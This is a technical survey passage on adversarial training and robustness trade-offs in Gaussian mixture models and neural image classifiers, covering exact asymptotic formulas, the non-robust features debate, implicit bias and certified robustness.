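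In Min and colleagues' regression experiments, more data began to hurt at a perturbation budget between 0.6 and 0.8 for standard Gaussian inputs, and between 4 and 7 for inputs equal to 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean 5. They suggest that the spacing between whole numbers protects the Poisson data. But scale may explain most of the difference, because the average absolute value of an input is 0.8 for the Gaussian data and 6 for the Poisson data.

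With many coordinates, the weights interact, so the single-coordinate argument is no longer enough to determine whether more data makes the classifier worse. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi note that a linear loss is convenient because it gives a closed-form solution, but accuracy can behave very differently with nonlinear losses. Their formulas for nonlinear losses give the accuracy curves directly when n and d grow together.

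### Evidence from networks

Min and colleagues say that researchers have observed similar behaviour on MNIST at realistic budgets, and cite the curves of Tsipras and colleagues. In those experiments, adversarial training improved standard accuracy with few training images and reduced it with many. This is the kind of widening gap Chen and colleagues describe, and it can occur even if the adversarially trained network doesn't get worse with more data.

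Even the widening gap may depend on how the networks were trained. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) found that an adversarially trained MNIST network had lower standard error than an ordinary one. The advantage was largest with few training images, and both networks approached the same small error as more were added. They attribute the difference between their result and that of Tsipras and colleagues to a different initialisation, which made training work better.

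On CIFAR-10, at budgets from 1/255 to 4/255, they found the same narrowing gap in standard error as in their later work. This is consistent with the Gaussian example, where at ε = 0.06 going from 100 to 1,000 examples raises both standard and robust accuracy. Standard accuracy starts to fall only when the learner has enough data to identify and drop the weak coordinates. The CIFAR-10 networks may not have reached that point, or the images may contain few useful features that the attack can reverse.

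## What the exact formulas predict

When the number of training examples n and the dimension d are both large, an adversarially trained linear classifier has almost the same accuracy whichever training set of that size it is trained on. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi derived formulas for this accuracy at each ratio α = n/d and compared them with simulations in 400 dimensions. In the simulations, μ had random Gaussian coordinates and a length of about 1, and the noise had standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, so the best possible standard accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1%. Each simulated point is an average of 100 runs, and the points lie almost exactly on the predicted curves.

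The training budget equals the test budget in all of these curves. Their shape depends on the norm and on whether the training set is robustly separable, meaning that some linear classifier classifies every training point correctly even after the worst perturbation within the budget. The training set is robustly separable when α is below a threshold, which falls as the budget grows.

### Why ℓ2 adversarial training raises standard accuracy

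On robustly separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to a max-margin direction, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training point. An ℓ2 attack moves every point closer to the boundary by the same distance ε, whatever the weights, so the best direction doesn't change. Ordinary and adversarial training therefore produce the same classifier, and standard accuracy stays constant as ε grows.

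Once the budget is too large for robust separability, standard accuracy rises with ε at every α that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi plotted. The condition for a minimum of the training loss explains why. Setting the gradient to zero gives

Σ p_i y_i x_i / Σ p_i = ε w/‖w‖₂, where p_i = -L'( y_i⟨w,x_i⟩ - ε‖w‖₂ )

The left side is a weighted average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The trained weights point along this average, and its length must equal ε. Points that the classifier gets wrong, or only just right, have the largest p_i, and they dominate the average just above the separability limit. If all p_i were equal, the average would be the sample mean, which has length √(1 + 1/α). As ε approaches that length, the weights shrink towards zero, all the scores become similar, and the direction of the weights approaches that of the sample mean. The curves end at ε = √(1 +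 1/α) because zero weights minimise the loss for any larger ε.

When the noise is equal in every direction and nothing else is known about μ, the sample mean is the best available estimate of its direction. Adversarial training therefore regularises the classifier towards a better one. The formulas give these values:

| α = n/d | Largest ℓ2 budget with robust separability | Standard accuracy up to that budget | Standard accuracy as the weights approach zero |
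|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 70.2% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 71.8% | 79.3% |

At α = 2, the gain can reach 7.5 percentage points, but only as ε approaches 1.22. An ε that large exceeds the length of μ, so no classifier could beat guessing under such an attack. A strong ordinary penalty on ‖w‖₂ would also move the weights towards the sample mean, so the gain isn't specific to adversarial training.

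Robust accuracy, in contrast, falls steadily as ε grows. High robust accuracy on the training set is also a poor guide to robust accuracy on new inputs. At α = 2 and ε just below 0.33, the classifier correctly classifies every attacked training point but only about 60% of attacked test points. Someone who knew μ could reach about 75% on the test points.

### The fall, rise and fall under ℓ∞ attacks

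An ℓ∞ attack moves the points towards the boundary by ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which depends on the weights. Adversarial training therefore changes the classifier even on robustly separable data. It accepts a smaller Euclidean margin in exchange for a smaller ‖w‖₁, and it does this partly by setting weights to zero. Because μ spreads its signal over all the coordinates, this lowers standard accuracy. In the table, budgets are multiples of 1/√d, the typical size of a coordinate of μ:

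| α | Largest ℓ∞ budget with robust separability | Standard accuracy at ε = 0 | Standard accuracy at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.07 | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| 1 | 1.11 | 70.2% | 68.6% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 71.8% | 71.5% |

At the point where robust separability ends, almost two thirds of the weights are zero for α = 0.5, compared with about a fifth for α = 2.

Beyond this budget, standard accuracy rises because the classifier begins to average over more of the training points, as it does under ℓ2 attacks. With more data, the training points stop being robustly separable at a smaller budget, so the rise starts earlier.

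Standard accuracy finally falls because of soft-thresholding. At large budgets the scores are small, and the trained weights are close to the sample mean with every coordinate moved towards zero by ε. At α = 2, a classifier with exactly these weights has a standard accuracy of 79.3% when ε is close to zero, 74.8% at ε = 1.22/√d and 63.5% at ε = 2.45/√d. Standard accuracy peaks where the loss from discarding coordinates begins to outweigh the gain from averaging, and this point also depends on α.

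As the test attack gets stronger, robust accuracy falls almost linearly while the data are robustly separable. At some values of α, it then rises because the classifier improves faster than the attack strengthens.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found a similar fall, rise and fall in standard accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. For these attacks, the dual norm is the size of the largest weight, so adversarial training makes the weights more equal in size. Near the attack budget at which the weights become zero, the classifier keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the sample mean. At α = 2, this classifier has a standard accuracy of 74.3%, compared with 79.3% for a classifier that uses the sample mean itself. The simulations for ℓ1 attacks used a general convex solver because gradient descent was extremely slow.

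### Why there is no double descent

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that, at a fixed budget, standard accuracy always fell as d/n grew. They saw no double descent in their setting. Double descent occurs in many regression problems, where test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit the training data, and then falls again.

*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) reached the same conclusion with the hinge loss and ℓ∞ attacks. It derived its own exact formulas and compared them with simulations in 200 dimensions. Standard and robust error both fell as the training set grew, and a second sharp drop began just after the data stopped being robustly separable. The formulas of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi show the same pattern for ordinary training. Standard accuracy rises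 only from 68% at α = 0.5 to 73% at α = 3.7, where the data stop being separable without an attack. Most of the rise toward 84.1% comes at larger α.

Least-squares regression probably behaves differently because the length of the weight vector affects every prediction. In classification with a decreasing loss such as the logistic, the weight vector becomes infinitely long at the threshold, but its length doesn't affect the predictions. Taheri and colleagues note that earlier work on adversarially trained linear regression did find double descent.

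This doesn't show that larger classifiers are safe in general, because changing d/n here changes the dimension of the data along with the size of the model. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi mention that double descent does occur in ordinary classification when the classifier is trained on only some of the coordinates. They suggest extending the analysis to random-features models (two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer), whose size can vary while the data stays the same. Taheri and colleagues expect this extension to be difficult because the worst perturbation no longer has a simple formula, and they propose approximating it with a linearised attack.

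### Training against a stronger attack than the test

Taheri and colleagues also let the training budget differ from the test budget. For ℓ∞ test budgets of 0.5/√d and 0.9/√d, the training budget that gave the highest robust accuracy was usually larger than the test budget, but it shrank as the training set grew.

The best possible learner for a Gaussian μ, described earlier, suggests why. It multiplies the sample mean by α/(1 + α) and then soft-thresholds it at the test budget ε. This gives the same direction as soft-thresholding the original sample mean at

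ε(1 + 1/α)

For a test budget of 0.5/√d, the threshold is 0.75/√d at α = 2 and 0.55/√d at α = 10. The formula reproduces both observations, although a classifier trained with the hinge loss isn't exactly a soft-thresholded mean. The extra training budget compensates for noise in the estimate of μ, and more data reduce that noise.

For ℓ2 attacks and equal noise in every direction, the best training budget does not depend on the test budget. The attack subtracts the same amount from the argument of Φ whatever the weights, so the training budget that gives the best standard accuracy also gives the best robust accuracy. Taheri and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, every ℓ2 training budget between 0 and 1 achieves the lowest possible robust error.

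Under ℓ∞ attacks, the effect of adversarial training on standard accuracy depends on the amount of data. Taheri and colleagues report that at very small α the training budget made no difference to standard accuracy. At intermediate α, some adversarial training raised standard accuracy, and at large α adversarial training lowered it. The formulas of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi imply a slight loss even at small α. These results are probably compatible, because at α = 0.5 standard accuracy falls gradually, by 3.5 points in total, as the budget rises from 0 to about 2/√d.

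### Features that cost nothing to defend

The curves so far are for equal noise in all coordinates. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) divides the coordinates into blocks that differ in variance, in how much they matter for the label, and in how strongly the adversary can change them. All inputs come from a single Gaussian centred at zero rather than a mixture, and the label is the sign of ⟨θ,x⟩ plus noise, for some fixed vector θ. Training can also protect some blocks more than others.

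Robust error is the sum of standard error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attack can flip. With a single block, adversarial training doesn't help when data are plentiful. Its standard and robust errors differ from those of ordinary training by at most a constant times 1/α. This resembles the ℓ2 result for mixtures with equal noise, where both kinds of training converge to the same direction as the amount of data grows.

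With several blocks, the choice of which to protect matters even when data are unlimited. Tanner and colleagues compared three defences on two equally useful blocks, one easier to attack than the other. Defences that protected the vulnerable block more had higher standard error and lower boundary error. Robust error fell only when the drop in boundary error exceeded the rise in standard error. They also derive a condition under which shifting protection lowers robust error, and it always holds for sufficiently weak attacks. Protecting every block equally worked well because the robust block has a larger margin and loses little from the extra protection. They report similar behaviour on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images.

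If the adversary mostly perturbs inputs in directions orthogonal to θ, a large enough training budget brings the boundary error to zero without lowering standard accuracy. Those directions carry no information about the label, so the classifier can ignore them. If the adversary perturbs inputs in directions aligned with θ, ignoring those directions lowers accuracy, and a single intermediate training budget gives the lowest robust error.

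In a Gaussian mixture, the coordinates that can be defended without reducing standard accuracy are those with zero weight in the Bayes-optimal classifier, Σ^(-1)μ. A mean of zero doesn't guarantee zero weight. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, the second had a mean of zero, but ignoring it reduced standard accuracy by almost 15 points.

Tanner and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training is just ordinary regularisation. Even with the best penalty on ‖w‖₂² for each training budget, the standard error still depended on the budget. For small budgets, adversarial training behaves approximately like ordinary training with two added penalties, one on the length of w and one on its squared length, both measured in the geometry of the defence.

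### How accuracy changes during training

The formulas of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi describe a classifier after training has converged. Sabelli instead predicts the whole course of ℓ2 adversarial training on a two-class mixture. Training uses stochastic gradient descent with a new example at every step, so n grows as training continues. The two classes may have different covariance matrices, as long as the matrices share eigenvectors.

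Robust error can be predicted because it depends on the weights through only a few numbers: their inner products with the class means, the variance of the score in each class, and the length of the weight vector, which is needed because of the attack. A system of differential equations describes how these numbers change during training, with one unit of time for every d steps. The gap between the equations and a training run shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d. Simulations of logistic regression on a mixture approach the predicted curve as d grows.

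Sabelli's results on step sizes concern a simpler problem, least-squares regression on a single Gaussian. Without label noise or an attack, a suitable constant step size brings the weights steadily closer to the best ones. Under adversarial training, no constant step size guarantees this, probably because the attack leaves an error on every example even at the best weights, so the random steps never shrink to zero. Sabelli also shows that this adversarial training is equivalent, up to constant factors, to ordinary least squares with a changing step size and a changing penalty on ‖w‖₂². When training converges, the result is ridge regression, where the penalty is fixed. This supports the view that ℓ2 adversarial training acts as regularisation, at least for regression.

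### Unequal noise and unlimited data

With more data, the curves for ℓ2 attacks and equal noise show no conflict between standard and robust accuracy. Unequal noise can restore the conflict, as the formula for a known distribution, (Σ + λI)^(-1)μ, shows. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi extend their formulas to unequal noise, but they assume that μ is an eigenvector of Σ. Under this assumption, Σ^(-1)μ and (Σ + λI)^(-1)μ both point along μ, which excludes the cases where an ℓ2 conflict arises. Taheri and colleagues' formulas don't require this assumption, although their main numerical examples use equal noise.

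*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* makes the role of unequal noise precise. It studies transformers whose attention layers omit the usual softmax step. Each transformer receives N unaltered, labelled examples from a mixture, then classifies one attacked input. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it has to infer each new mixture from the examples. The mixtures all have the same μ and Σ, but in randomly rotated coordinates.

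The result depends on r, the number of distinct noise variances among the directions in which μ has a component. This number is 1 when the noise variances are all equal or when μ is an eigenvector of Σ. If r = 1, ordinary training on unlimited data gives the lowest possible ℓ2 robust error. If r is 2 or more, the error from ordinary training stays above that minimum by a fixed amount, however many mixtures and examples are available.

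Adversarial training on T mixtures does approach the lowest robust error. The excess is at most of order

1/√T + 1/N

if the transformer has at least r layers. Each layer can multiply μ by Σ once more, so L layers can combine μ, Σμ and so on up to Σ^(L-1)μ, and r such terms are enough to form the optimal robust weights. In simulations with d = 100 and r = 10, a ten-layer transformer essentially reached the lowest robust error. Two layers came close, so r layers are sufficient but not always necessary. A ten-layer transformer with ordinary training stayed far from it.

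Adversarial training can lower the transformers' standard accuracy even with unlimited data. Whether the optimal robust classifier also loses standard accuracy depends on r. If r = 1, the optimal robust classifier is also Bayes-optimal, so it loses none. If r is 2 or more, any positive budget below ‖μ‖₂ turns it away from the Bayes-optimal direction, and it loses some standard accuracy. The size of the loss depends on the distribution, and was about 2 percentage points in the earlier ℓ2 example with one very low-noise coordinate, where r is 2.

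To come within the same fixed distance of the lowest possible error, the transformer needs one example in its input for ordinary classification but on the order of √d examples for robust classification. Schmidt and colleagues found the same gap for learners trained on a single mixture.

### Which trade-offs survive a change of loss

The shape of the curves depends partly on the loss function. With a linear loss and a limit on the length of w, ℓ2 adversarial training gives the sample mean at every budget below the sample mean's length, so standard accuracy at α = 2 would stay at 79.3%. With the logistic loss, it starts at 71.8% because training on separable data comes to rely on the points nearest the boundary, and it rises as a larger budget corrects this. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the linear loss gives the soft-thresholded sample mean from the start, so standard accuracy only falls as the budget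 grows.

The rise in standard accuracy therefore comes from correcting a weakness in ordinary training on limited data. The rise disappears when the loss changes, and under ℓ∞ attacks it also disappears when data are plentiful.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the final fall in standard accuracy remains with either loss function, because the optimal robust classifier has lower standard accuracy than the Bayes-optimal classifier. With unlimited data and the same Gaussian μ, the optimal robust classifier's standard accuracy is 83.0% at ε = 0.5/√d and 79.3% at ε = 1/√d, compared with 84.1% for the Bayes-optimal classifier. Its robust accuracy is higher than the Bayes-optimal classifier's, at 74.1% compared with 72.6% for the smaller budget and 65.1% compared with 58.0% for the larger one. Under ℓ2 attacks on balanced classes, the optimal robust classifier has lower standard accuracy only if the noise is unequal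 across directions and μ isn't an eigenvector of Σ.

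## Whether trained networks fail for the reasons the model gives

In the Gaussian mixture, a classifier can be fragile because it relies on features that an attack can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image networks are fragile for the same reason. In their main experiment, networks learned to classify ordinary photographs from adversarially perturbed training images whose labels all looked wrong. This is good evidence that the perturbations contain information about the classes, but much weaker evidence that accuracy and robustness have to conflict, because the experiment would also succeed on data where a classifier could be both accurate and robust.

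### Noise distance and attack distance

Ilyas and colleagues analyse two Gaussian classes with means ±μ and covariance Σ. Their learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, then classifies by the sign of ⟨Σ^(-1)μ,x⟩, the Bayes-optimal rule. Like Bhagoji and colleagues, they attribute vulnerability to a mismatch between the noise and the attack budget. The rule is most sensitive in directions with little noise, but an ℓ2 budget allows equally large perturbations in every direction.

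They measure vulnerability by how far an adversary can raise the learner's loss, the negative log-likelihood. Suppose the adversary pays a penalty proportional to the squared length of the perturbation, at a rate set by C. Up to a constant factor, a direction with noise variance v then adds

(Cv/(Cv - 1))² - 1

to the loss, as long as Cv is above 1. With C = 2, two directions of variance 1 add 6 in total, while variances of 1.4 and 0.6 add about 36. For a given total variance, equal noise in every direction makes the learner least vulnerable.

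The formula doesn't contain μ. It measures how atypical of its own class an adversary can make an input look, even if the attack pushes the input away from the other class. The earlier formulas for robust accuracy are a better guide to classification errors.

Adversarial training in this model still learns the true mean, but it overestimates the noise. For budgets below some limit, a variance of v becomes

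v/2 + a + √(av + v²/4)

where a is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. This adds between a and 2a to every variance, which matters most in directions with little noise. The optimal robust classifier for ℓ2 attacks is similar, since it adds the same λ to every variance.

The extra variance also turns the weights towards μ. In the earlier ℓ2 example, where one coordinate has very low variance, the Bayes-optimal weights are 85 degrees from μ and the optimal robust weights are 27 degrees from it. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this rotation is why the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people.

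### Learning from labels that look wrong

To test whether image networks use fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then relabelled it with the target. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels:

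| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The last row is the most striking because, if every dog has the label "cat", a network that learned what dogs look like would call the dogs in the test set cats. The new networks must instead have learned something from the perturbations that also helps on clean images.

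The Tsipras model behaves the same way. Suppose p = 0.95, η = 0.03, there are 10,000 weak coordinates, and the adversary shifts each of them by 0.06 towards the other class. After relabelling, the weak coordinates have the same distribution as those of clean inputs from the new class, but the strong coordinate disagrees with the new label 95% of the time. The best classifier for the relabelled data therefore gives the strong coordinate a negative weight, yet it still classifies 99.4% of clean inputs correctly. The networks lost far more accuracy, so the model matches them only qualitatively.

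Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks on the ResNet-50. This fits the idea that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile features.

In another experiment, they tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same internal features for both. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a network with good standard accuracy and some robustness. When they matched the features of an ordinary network instead, the new network had almost no robustness.

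### Perturbations that carry no information

Some adversarial perturbations contain nothing that helps a network classify clean inputs. In the example from Suggala and colleagues, a classifier is fragile because it has leftover random weights on coordinates that are zero in every clean input. A new classifier trained on relabelled data made from those perturbations would rely on these coordinates, so its accuracy on clean inputs would be no better than chance.

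Nakkiran made a similar point in a 2019 discussion of the work in the journal *Distill*. He constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a network trained on them didn't learn to classify clean images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such adversarial examples exist, but they claim that useful fragile features exist too, and that ordinary training will use them unless something discourages it.

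Goh raised two other objections in the same discussion. One was that perturbations toward random targets might also slightly alter robust features, which a network could then learn from. Goh found that this leakage could account for a small amount of test accuracy. It can't easily explain the results with fixed targets, where the robust features point to the wrong class.

Goh also noted that a feature can count as useful and fragile even if its fragile part is useless. Suppose one coordinate has mean 2 and noise 1, and another has mean 0 and noise 0.001. The first plus 1,000 times the second predicts the label correctly 92% of the time, and a change of 0.01 in the second coordinate can reverse the prediction. But only the first coordinate carries any signal. A classifier trained on relabelled data would learn the second coordinate and score 50% on clean inputs. The actual networks did much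 better than chance, so features of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested fragile and robust features outside supervised classification. The fragile features were of little use to methods that learn from images without labels, such as contrastive learning and diffusion models, while the robust features remained useful. The paper describes fragile features as shortcuts tied to one kind of training. This doesn't contradict the relabelling result, since a shortcut can predict labels on new images. Networks trained in the ordinary way on images containing only robust features were also largely non-robust under AutoAttack, which casts doubt on the idea that removing fragile features from the data is enough to make a network robust.

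### Robust networks that training misses

A network may use fragile features even when it could be just as accurate without them. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) prove this in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* for Gaussian mixtures with many clusters. The k cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and the noise has standard deviation at most 1. All inputs from a cluster share a label, and each label belongs to a sizeable fraction of the clusters.

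The classifier is a two-layer ReLU network. Each neuron outputs ⟨w,x⟩ + b if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the network adds up the outputs with positive or negative weights. A robust network needs only one neuron per cluster, with w equal to 4/d times the cluster's centre and b = -2. The neuron outputs about 2 for inputs from its own cluster and zero for the others. An attack must then have size of order √d, comparable to the distance between clusters, to change the prediction.

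Gradient training finds a different network. Frei and colleagues use an earlier result about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, the weights converge in direction to a solution of the first-order conditions for the widest margin. Frei and colleagues prove that every such solution classifies nearly all clean inputs correctly, but that an attack of order √(d/k) changes nearly all of its predictions. The same perturbation works for every input of a class and every network that training might reach. It is a small multiple of

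Σ_j y_j μ_j

where μ_j is the centre of cluster j and y_j its label.

The trained network is fragile because it remains sensitive to all k cluster directions at once. An input gets its evidence from one cluster, but the adversary can add a little false evidence in every direction, and these small amounts add up across clusters as they did across coordinates in the earlier argument.

By elimination, the cause here is the implicit bias of training, meaning its preference for some of the many networks that fit the data. A shortage of data can't explain the failure, because the theorem holds for training sets from about k ln²d examples up to sizes larger than any fixed power of d. The distribution can't explain it either, because a robust and accurate network exists, and using a wider network doesn't help. The support vector machine in the Tsipras model also missed a robust classifier, but the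 robust one was less accurate on clean inputs.

The relabelling experiment would also succeed on these clusters. A linear classifier with weights Σ_j y_j μ_j classifies almost every clean input correctly, and one trained on relabelled inputs would learn this direction from the perturbations. So the experiment can't show whether networks need fragile features to be accurate or use them without needing them. Ilyas and colleagues give a similar example, in which ordinary training finds a fragile classifier although a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

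### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, propose changing the neurons so that training finds the robust solution. Each neuron outputs

max(0, ⟨w,x⟩)^p / ‖w‖^(p-1)

which is the ordinary ReLU when p = 1. They conjecture that ReLU neurons learn the average direction of each class, while neurons with p of 3 or somewhat more learn the individual clusters. For d = 10,000, centres of length 100 at right angles and very little noise, their results imply that the following attacks are just long enough to change the prediction:

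| Number of clusters | Neurons that learn class averages | Neurons that learn clusters, p = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 71 |
| 16 | 25 | 71 |
| 100 | 10 | 71 |
| 400 | 5 | 71 |

With one cluster per class, both solutions are equally robust. Implicit bias of this kind therefore can't explain fragility in the ordinary two-class mixture.

The power p makes many small changes count for less than one large one. With 100 clusters, half in each class, an attack of length 30 spread evenly over all of them shifts the input by 3% of a centre's length along each cluster direction. With p = 1, the 50 opposing clusters contribute 50 × 0.03 = 1.5, while the correct cluster contributes at most 0.97. With p = 3, the opposing clusters contribute about 0.001, compared with 0.91 from the correct cluster.

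Min and Vidal prove only part of the conjecture, for training data that consist of the exact cluster centres. When training starts from very small weights, each neuron first turns towards a weighted sum of the inputs that activate it, and only later grows. With p = 1 the inputs count equally, which pulls the neuron towards the class average, while with p = 3 the inputs closest to its direction dominate and pull it towards a single cluster. In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the trained networks closely matched the predicted ones.

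Min and Vidal then trained networks to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, which made each digit a hidden subclass. Networks with larger p were more robust and had slightly higher standard accuracy. However, the neurons didn't learn individual digits, and larger p also helped on ordinary digit classification, which has no such subclasses. So the new activation may work for a different reason than the one in the theory.

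All of this concerns ordinary training, but adversarial training has an implicit bias too. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, find that the optimisation algorithm and the architecture can both significantly affect how robust the adversarially trained network is. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) noted that it was unclear why gradient methods tend to learn fragile networks where robust ones exist. There is now an explanation for two-layer networks trained on clustered data, but nobody has shown that it applies to deep networks trained on photographs.

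### Attacks that change the right answer

Robust error always uses the original label, so it also counts attacks that make another label more likely. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) separate these from "consistent" attacks, which change the classifier's answer but not the true score that determines how probable each label is.

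In this setting, inputs come from a single Gaussian, and labels depend on ⟨θ,x⟩ for some fixed vector θ. A consistent attack must be orthogonal to θ, so it can exploit only the component of the classifier's weights w that is orthogonal to θ. For ℓ2 attacks, restricting the adversary to consistent perturbations is equivalent to multiplying its budget by the sine of the angle between w and θ.

The same reasoning works for the two-class mixture with equal noise, where μ plays the role of θ. In the example with 10,000 coordinates of mean 0.03 and noise 1, the sample mean has these approximate accuracies at an ℓ2 budget of 1:

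| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under any attack | Accuracy under consistent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | 45% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 85.7% | 91.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| Unlimited | 99.87% | 97.7% | 99.87% |

With 100 examples, consistent attacks cause nearly all the damage because the weights are mostly noise. With unlimited data, consistent attacks have no effect, and every successful attack moves the input towards the other class. The definition therefore matters much more when fragility comes from the distribution than when it comes from a shortage of data.

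Vilucchio and colleagues likewise find that the error under consistent attacks falls faster than the usual robust error as the training set grows. In their setting, the error under consistent attacks stays above zero at any finite ratio of examples to dimensions, because even the best estimate of θ remains slightly off. They count an attack as consistent only if it leaves the true score unchanged, which excludes some attacks that preserve the more likely label. Their figures are therefore a lower bound on the errors that label-preserving attacks cause.

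Vilucchio and colleagues also varied how many features the classifier uses. As the number of features grew, the usual robust error rose slightly, while the error under consistent attacks fell, then rose again when the number became extremely large. They suggest this might explain why studies disagree about whether larger networks are more robust.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang et al., 2022) redefines robust error instead of restricting the attack. The new definition compares the classifier's predicted probabilities at the altered input with the true class probabilities there. A classifier that always outputs the true probabilities then has zero error at every attack budget, so accuracy and robustness can't conflict.

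In the Gaussian mixture, the equal-weight classifier would be acceptable under this definition even at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, where its robust accuracy under the usual definition is 0.13%. As with the definition of Suggala and colleagues, whether that is reasonable depends on whose judgement is used as the reference. For photographs, human judgement is the only practical reference, because nobody knows the true probabilities. By that standard, the small study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that most of the best CIFAR-10 network's failures would still count as failures under a better definition.

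### Certificates from nearly Gaussian features

If a network's internal features follow a Gaussian mixture, one can use the theory to build a classifier with a robustness guarantee. Emmanouilidis and colleagues fit one Gaussian to the features of each class and choose the class with the highest probability. The margin between the top two classes gives a certified radius, and no change to the features with a smaller ℓ2 norm can alter the predicted class. For two classes with means ±μ and equal noise, this radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary.

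An adversary changes pixels, not features. If the network stretches distances near an image by at most a factor of L, dividing the radius by L gives a guarantee for the image itself. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracies were:

| ℓ2 budget ε | Gaussian features | Best earlier method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard accuracy) | 90.1% | 86.2% |
| 0.25 | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 60.2% |
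| 1.0 | 40.5% | 39.5% |

On ImageNet at ε = 1, the method certified 45.7% of images, compared with 67.0% for the best diffusion-based method. It took under 3 minutes per image instead of 36.

These figures are less reliable than "certified" suggests, because Emmanouilidis and colleagues only estimate L. If the estimate is too low, the certified radius is too large.

The features also came from an unusual network, a version of CLIP (a model trained on images and text) that had already undergone adversarial training. Emmanouilidis and colleagues then trained it further to make its features more Gaussian. Their success shows that a network can learn features that suit the Gaussian mixture model, but not that ordinary networks have such features or fail because of them.

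The guarantee for a single image follows from the formula for the class scores, so it holds even if the features aren't Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption matters for predicting what share of images the method can certify. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the true features and the fitted mixture is at most D, the certified accuracy is at most √(D/2) below what the mixture predicts. A divergence of 0.02 allows a shortfall of up to 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 2 allows up to 100, which makes the bound useless. Divergences add up across independent features, so a divergence of only 0.004 in each of 500 features gives a total of 2.
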